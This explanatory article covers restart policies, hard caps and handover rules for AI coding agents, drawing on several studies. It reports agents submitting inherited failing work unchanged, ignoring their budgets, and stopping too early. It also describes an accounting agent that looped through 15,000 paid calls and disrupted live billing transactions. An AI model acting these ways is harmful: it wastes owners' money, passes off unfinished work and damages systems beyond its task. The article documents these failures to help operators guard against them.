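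Larger models can also need the record of a failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Removing a failed tool call caused Llama models to make severe errors in deciding when to stop. Keeping the call and adding a new message about the failure avoided these errors.

Inherited files can do more damage than inherited text. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave five frontier agents code that an earlier agent had submitted as finished although it failed the hidden tests. The new agents received the original request but no warning about the code. On DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks, their success rates were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than when they started from the original code.

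The agents tended to accept the old work as it was. In 59% to 88% of failed runs on DeepSWE, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. One agent looked through the inherited changes, ran the project's tests and submitted without editing anything, although it could pass the 11 failing tests when it started from the original code.

These cases were hard to spot because the median inherited version already passed 98.4% of the tests. RestartSmart instead leaves the original code in place, warns the agent and lets it decide whether to apply the old changes. Nobody has tested which of these precautions matters most. A prompt in *ReTerm* (2026), a method for training agents to recover from failures, also tells the agent to write a new test from the original request instead of relying on tests from the failed attempt.

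Changing the plan while keeping the agent's earlier exploration may also be enough. *PAUSE* (2026) resumed 223 failed coding attempts from a point before the first edit. The agent solved 9 when it simply continued, and 79 when it continued with a new repair plan written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Fresh runs with the same plans and a full budget solved 81, only two more, but took twice as many model calls and 22% more tokens.

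### What solvers keep

Solvers for logic problems restart much more often than agents do, partly because they lose little work by restarting. Glucose and similar solvers abandon their current choices but keep the clauses they have learned. For example, if a timetable solver finds that putting both mathematics and physics on Monday leads to a contradiction, it records that the two can't both be on Monday. This follows from the timetable's rules, so it remains true whatever the solver tries next, and the new search avoids that dead end.

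Many solvers also save the last value they assigned to each variable and try it first after a restart. Unlike a learned clause, a saved value doesn't constrain the solver, which can change it later. RestartSmart treats old edits similarly.

An agent's transcript mixes confirmed results with guesses. In the Matplotlib run that Shen and colleagues measured, the agent confirmed the spacing bug but then blamed the wrong class. The output that confirmed the bug would be as useful to a new run as a learned clause is to a restarted SAT solver, because anyone can reproduce it on the original code. The diagnosis was a guess, and passing it on as a fact could have led the new run into the same mistake.

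An agent often can't tell which of its conclusions are sound, unlike a solver, which can prove its clauses. A cautious handover would therefore treat as established only results that the new run can check, such as a command and its output, and label everything else as unverified.

The proof that one fixed cutoff is best assumes that failed runs provide no useful information for later ones. If useful information is kept from each run, later runs may be shorter or more likely to succeed, and the best cutoff can change from one run to the next. The restart value then has to be estimated from past runs that received the same kind of information.

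### Why some restarts helped and others didn't

The results on coding agents seem to conflict. Shen and colleagues found large gains from restarting at measured restart points, while Srinivasan and colleagues found losses almost everywhere. Three differences between the experiments account for most of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Basis for restarting | Budget of the new run | Tasks counted | Change in success |
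|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues, SWE-agent | Scores with a within-task AUC of about 0.5 | 55k of 75k tokens | All | −8 points |
| Shen and colleagues, fixed rule | None: every run restarts at step 10 | 90 of 100 steps | Only those with mixed results | −7 points |
| Shen and colleagues, restart points | Measured continuation values | About 93 of 100 steps | Only those with mixed results | +13 points |
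| Wang and colleagues, cold restart | FailFast, 25% target | Full | All | +0.2 points |
| Wang and colleagues, RestartSmart | FailFast, 25% target | Full, plus the old edits | All | +5.2 points |

Shen and colleagues tested two restart policies with the same agent and tasks, and both left the new run nearly the same budget. Restarting every run at step 10 lost 7 points, while restarting only where the measured values justified it gained 13, so the information available to the controller matters. But the 13-point gain assumes a controller that never stops a run that would have succeeded, and no monitor tested so far comes close to that.

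The size of the new run's budget explains much of the difference between the two experiments with cold restarts and imperfect signals. Srinivasan and colleagues made the new run share a budget cap with the old one, and success fell. Wang and colleagues gave the new run a full budget, and success stayed about the same while token use rose by 18%. Wang's monitor may also have detected some bad runs, because it waited at least 20 steps and used more information. An owner with a fixed budget should expect a result closer to Srinivasan's unless the stop comes very early. The restart points came at step 7 on average, which left almost the whole budget for the new run.

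The reported gains from measured restart points are larger than they would be in ordinary use, because Shen and colleagues counted only the 21 of their 150 tasks with mixed results, where restarting can help most. A gain of 13 points on those tasks is about 2 points over all 150.

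## Setting a hard cap and giving up on a task

Restarting helps only on tasks that the agent can sometimes solve. Nobody can be sure in advance whether the agent can solve a given task, but each failed run makes it more likely that it can't.

### What repeated failures imply

Suppose each run of a task succeeds with the same unknown probability *p*, and every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before the first run. The chance that *k* runs in a row fail is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over all these values, which is 1/(*k* + 1). The chance that *k* + 1 runs fail is 1/(*k* + 2). After *k* failures, the next run therefore fails with probability (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) and succeeds with probability

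1/(*k* + 2).

This starting belief, called a uniform prior, is too hopeful for agents that solve most tasks either nearly always or nearly never, as Shen and colleagues' agent did. A beta distribution can describe such agents. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and when both are below 1, it puts most of the probability near 0 and 1. After *k* failures, the chance that the next run succeeds is

*a*/(*a* + *b* + *k*).

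The uniform prior is the case where *a* and *b* are both 1.

| Failures so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| Beta(0.3, 0.3) | 50% | 19% | 12% | 8% | 7% | 5% |

If a solution is worth $20 and a run costs $3, another run is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 3/20, or 15%. The owner should give up after five failures with the uniform prior and after two with Beta(0.3, 0.3).

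Looking one run ahead is enough to decide whether to stop. A success ends the task and a failure can only lower the estimated chance of success, so once the next run isn't worth its cost, no later run will be either. This makes the problem monotone in Ferguson's sense. The argument fails if runs get cheaper or if each one leaves something useful for the next, because a later run could then be worth its cost even if the next one isn't.

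### Fitting the estimate to real attempts

*FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, reports how many of 500 tasks a base model solved within 1 to 11 attempts. Only unsolved tasks received another attempt, so the increase from one total to the next is the number of tasks solved by that additional attempt.

| Attempt | Chance of success on tasks still unsolved | Tokens per extra solution |
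|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 8 million |
| 2 | 12% | 20 million |
| 3 | 10% | 23 million |
| 4 | 9% | 27 million |
| 5 | 5% | 48 million |
| 8 | 6% | 43 million |
| 11 | 2% | 160 million |

An owner who values a solution at 40 million tokens should stop after four attempts.

The first two success rates are enough to fit a beta prior. If *r*₁ is the rate on first attempts and *r*₂ the rate on second attempts, then *a* + *b* = *r*₂/(*r*₁ − *r*₂), and *a* is *r*₁ times that sum. Here *a* is about 0.20 and *b* about 0.52. This prior predicts that the model will solve 54% of the tasks within 11 attempts, and the model solved 61%. Assuming that every task has the same 28% chance of being solved on each attempt would predict 97%. If a run costs $3 and a solution is worth $20, the fitted prior justifies giving up after one failure.

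### Turn limits for coding agents

When an operator allows only one run per task, the hard cap is a limit on that run. Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested such limits on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They first let three models work until each stopped on its own. They then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those run lengths, which for Claude 4 Sonnet were 44, 52 and 64 steps. After every step, the agent received a message giving the number of steps left. In a further test, an agent that reached a lower limit without finishing received one extension, to the next limit.

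The table gives the number of tasks solved and the total cost.

| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75, $585 | 63, $408 | 62, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71, $447 | 65, $129 | 57, $198 |
| 50th percentile | 63, $384 | 52, $82 | 57, $163 |
| 25th percentile | 60, $313 | 26, $51 | 49, $120 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70, $387 | 64, $98 | 59, $174 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64, $324 | 55, $78 | 57, $123 |

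The best limit depends on what a solution is worth. Without a limit, Claude solved five more tasks than it did with the 50th-percentile limit extended to the 75th, at an extra cost of $198, or about $40 per additional task. Of the six options for Claude, the extended limit is best if a solution is worth $20, and having no limit is best if it is worth $100.

Gemini with no step limit cost three times as much as with the 75th-percentile limit and solved two fewer tasks. But its strictest limit, 19 steps, was far too low, and 63 tasks ended without a patch.

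Differences of a few tasks in 100 may be luck. The savings are also larger than most operators would see now, because Gao and Peng priced all input without the caching discount.

Gao and Peng recommend the extension because they think a fixed limit wastes steps on easy tasks. That explanation is doubtful, because an agent can finish early under either arrangement and both allow the same total number of steps. The arrangements differ only in the number the agent sees, so unless the savings of 6% to 24% were luck, the agents must have worked faster when they saw a lower number.

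One pair of runs fits this reading. On a Django task, Claude with a limit of 64 steps spent more than 30 on a test script that covered 15 classes at once, and it never produced a patch. With 52 steps and a 12-step extension, it changed the classes one by one and solved the task.

### Agents that ignore their budget

Other agents ignored the token counts they were shown. *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports experiments by Ramp Labs, which sells spending controls and so has an interest in the result. The main agent used GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task and a running count of how many it had used. None of more than 14,000 messages from models of several families mentioned the budget. Success rates, spending and the number of steps hardly changed, even when the prompt said that the score would fall as token use rose. The agent could also call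 a tool to request more budget, but never did in over 5,000 steps.

The two experiments used different models, agent programs and units, so it isn't clear why the agents reacted in only one of them. Steps may be easier to plan with than tokens.

Ramp Labs then paused the agent at the limit and made it choose between continuing and stopping. It chose to continue 97% of the time when the prompt presented continuing as the default, and 79% when the wording was neutral. An agent instructed to finish a task has little reason to stop before it is done.

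The next test had a separate model, the controller, make the decision. Ramp Labs used 100 tasks on which the agent had reached its limit, and the agent would solve half of them with more budget. The controller saw the task, the tokens used, the files changed, and the tests and commands run. It scored 1 for approving a run that succeeded, 0 for approving one that failed and ½ for refusing, so it should have approved whenever the chance of success was above one half. In some versions, the prompt also included right or wrong advice from "a colleague".

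| Controller | Correct decisions without advice | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 90% | 34% |

Without advice, only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than guessing. When the prompt gave the actual probability of success for each task, all six models were right every time. They could do the arithmetic but couldn't estimate the probability from the state of the work.

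Even the best of these controllers would often earn less than approving every extension. Opus 4.7 approved 72% of the runs that would succeed and 38% of those that would fail. Suppose half of the runs would succeed, a solution is worth $20, and an extension costs $3. Approving every extension gains 0.5 × $20 − $3 = $7 per task. Following Opus 4.7 gains 0.5 × 0.72 × $20 − 0.55 × $3 = $5.55, before counting the cost of the controller itself. Opus 4.7 does better only if an extension costs more than about $6.20, nearly a third of what the solution is worth.

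### Agents that stop too early

Some models instead stop too early. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked five models to discover hidden rules in three simulated environments. In one, the models had to work out how a program transformed sequences of letters. With a fixed number of experiments, they made 54 to 99 tool calls. When they could submit at any time, they made only 18 to 25, and Qwen3-235B's score fell by 6.44 points.

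Stopping early did not always lower scores. On a problem about the genetics of an invented organism, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls from 71 to 12 and scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points on two of the problems when it could choose how many steps to take. Luo and colleagues suggest that the fixed number of steps had been too small, but Gemini made fewer tool calls on both problems when it could choose.

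Newer models more often run out of time than stop too soon, at least on large programming jobs. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and agent program on 20 such jobs. One job was to port Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, to another programming language. Each combination attempted each job five times, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours that the agents did not know. GPT-5.5 then classified 526 failures from part of the collection, attributing 31.4% to timeouts and 7.6% to stopping too early.

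The tendency to stop early varies by model and agent program. For GPT-5.5 working in Codex, OpenAI's coding program, early stops made up 15% of failures. It also stopped well short of its call limit on ProgramBench. A larger cap doesn't help an agent that stops before reaching it. Its owner needs a check that tests the submitted work and returns it to the agent if it fails.

### What a cap would cut off on long tasks

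Runs in SWE-Marathon used a median of 7.6 million tokens and a mean of 27.2 million, and the longest used 877 million. These totals count cached tokens each time the model re-reads them. A few very large runs account for much of the total, so a cap could save many tokens, but its effect would differ greatly between tasks.

On a task to rewrite a robot-control program, successful runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed runs 9.0 million. A cap of 7.6 million would have stopped more than half of the failed runs and let more than half of the successful ones finish. On a task to match up protein networks, the medians were 18.5 million for successful runs and 19.5 million for failed ones, so the same cap would have stopped more than half of the successful runs.

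Desai and colleagues also ranked the runs of each task by token use. The fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. High token use was therefore only a weak sign of failure. If each fifth held 260 of the 1,300 runs, stopping the fifth that used the most tokens would have lost about 20 successes. The ranking also mixes different agents. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in one agent program and 4.8 million in another, so a single cap would be either too high for the first or too low for the second.

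An operator can find out how many successes a cap prevents by letting some runs continue far beyond it and counting those that succeed later. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for standard benchmarks. It allows up to 10 million tokens per run on TerminalBench and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, then finds the point in each recorded run where the usual time or step limit would have ended it. The method assumes that agents behave the same way under both limits, but Gao and Peng's results suggest that they may not if they can see the limit.

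### A $50,000 loop

A few runs cost so much that a cap is necessary even when nearly every solution is worth its price. In September 2026, the security firm Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a study of AI security in companies, described an accounting agent that ran up a cloud bill of about $50,000. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the case in the press.

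Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells the case in detail. A financial company had assigned the agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. It also disrupted live transactions because it could write directly to the billing databases.

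These figures come to about $3.30 per call and more than 250 calls a minute. At that rate, a $100 cap would have stopped the agent within seconds, after about 30 calls.

A spending alert would have come too late, because Amazon's cloud service logs a model call within minutes but doesn't show its cost in the billing data until a day later (InfoQ, 2026). The program that runs the agent therefore has to keep its own count of spending. Before each call, it should add the call's maximum cost to the amount already spent, and refuse the call if the total would exceed the cap. Agents that share a budget also need to share the count.

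Churchill also recommends limiting the rate of calls. A limit on identical calls would catch other loops. In one SWE-Marathon run, an agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Among runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, those with the least repetition of this kind succeeded 41.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% for those with the most.

Nobody knows how often agents get into such expensive loops. If one run in 10,000 cost $50,000, they would add an average of $5 per run. That is nearly as much as the $5.85 Claude averaged per task without a limit in Gao and Peng's experiment.

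A cap that prevents this can still be generous. A $100 cap is 17 times that average, so it would probably stop very few useful runs. Gao and Peng's strictest limit for Claude saved $272 but lost 15 solutions, or about $18 per lost solution. An owner who values a solution at $20 would have done better with no limit, as long as no run got into an expensive loop. On jobs like those in SWE-Marathon, where a single run can cost hundreds of dollars, a $100 cap would be far too low.

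### When to extend a limit

An operator can combine a low initial limit with a higher hard cap that no extension may exceed. When the agent reaches the initial limit, the operator applies the usual decision rule, using the price of the extension as the cost of continuing.

The operator can estimate the chance of success within the extension from past runs that reached the same limit. Suppose 40 past runs were unfinished at 50k tokens and 10 of them succeeded within the next 20k, which gives an estimated chance of 25%. If the extension costs $3 and a solution is worth $20, extending gains $5 − $3 = $2 on average. Suppose only 2 of the 30 runs still unfinished at 70k succeeded within another 20k. A second $3 extension would then return only $1.33 on average, so the run should end at 70k unless the records show a group of later successes like agent A's at 60k.

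An agent's opinion that it is nearly done is not a reason to extend the cap. Wrong advice from an imaginary colleague misled most of Ramp Labs' controllers, so a controller should probably see test results and code changes without the agent's comments.

### Passing the task to a person or another model

Giving up was worth zero in the examples so far, but an owner can often pass the task to someone else. Suppose a person would certainly solve it for *H* dollars, which is less than the solution is worth. One more run first costs *c* and has a chance *p* of making the person's work unnecessary. The run is worthwhile if

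*p* × *H* > *c*.

The value of the solution no longer matters, because the owner will get a solution either way. The table shows how many failures to accept before handing over the task.

| Person's price | Cost of a run | Chance of success needed | Uniform prior | Beta(0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3 | 30% | 2 failures | 1 failure |
| $100 | $3 | 3% | 32 failures | 10 failures |
| $100 | $3, plus $5 to review the result | 8% | 11 failures | 4 failures |

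When people's time is expensive, the answer depends heavily on the prior. It also depends on the time someone spends reviewing wrong patches, which owners can easily forget to count.

Switching to a second model is better than rerunning the first if the second has a higher chance of success per dollar on tasks the first has failed. The second model's overall success rate overstates its chance there because models tend to fail on the same tasks, as the two models in the SWE-bench repeats did. An owner can estimate that chance by running the second model on a sample of the first one's failures.

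If one model is clearly better, starting with that model may be best. In *FC-SWE*, a version of the base model trained with standard reinforcement learning solved 38.9% of tasks in one attempt, using 2.0 million tokens per task. The base model solved 36.3% in two attempts and used 4.1 million.

Some failures need a person's attention immediately, even if the budget allows more runs. The accounting agent should have handed over the corrupted record as soon as its tool failed, because retrying could not restore the missing value. The task itself may also be flawed, as were many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited. If several runs produce reasonable-looking patches that fail the same test, someone should read that test before starting another run.
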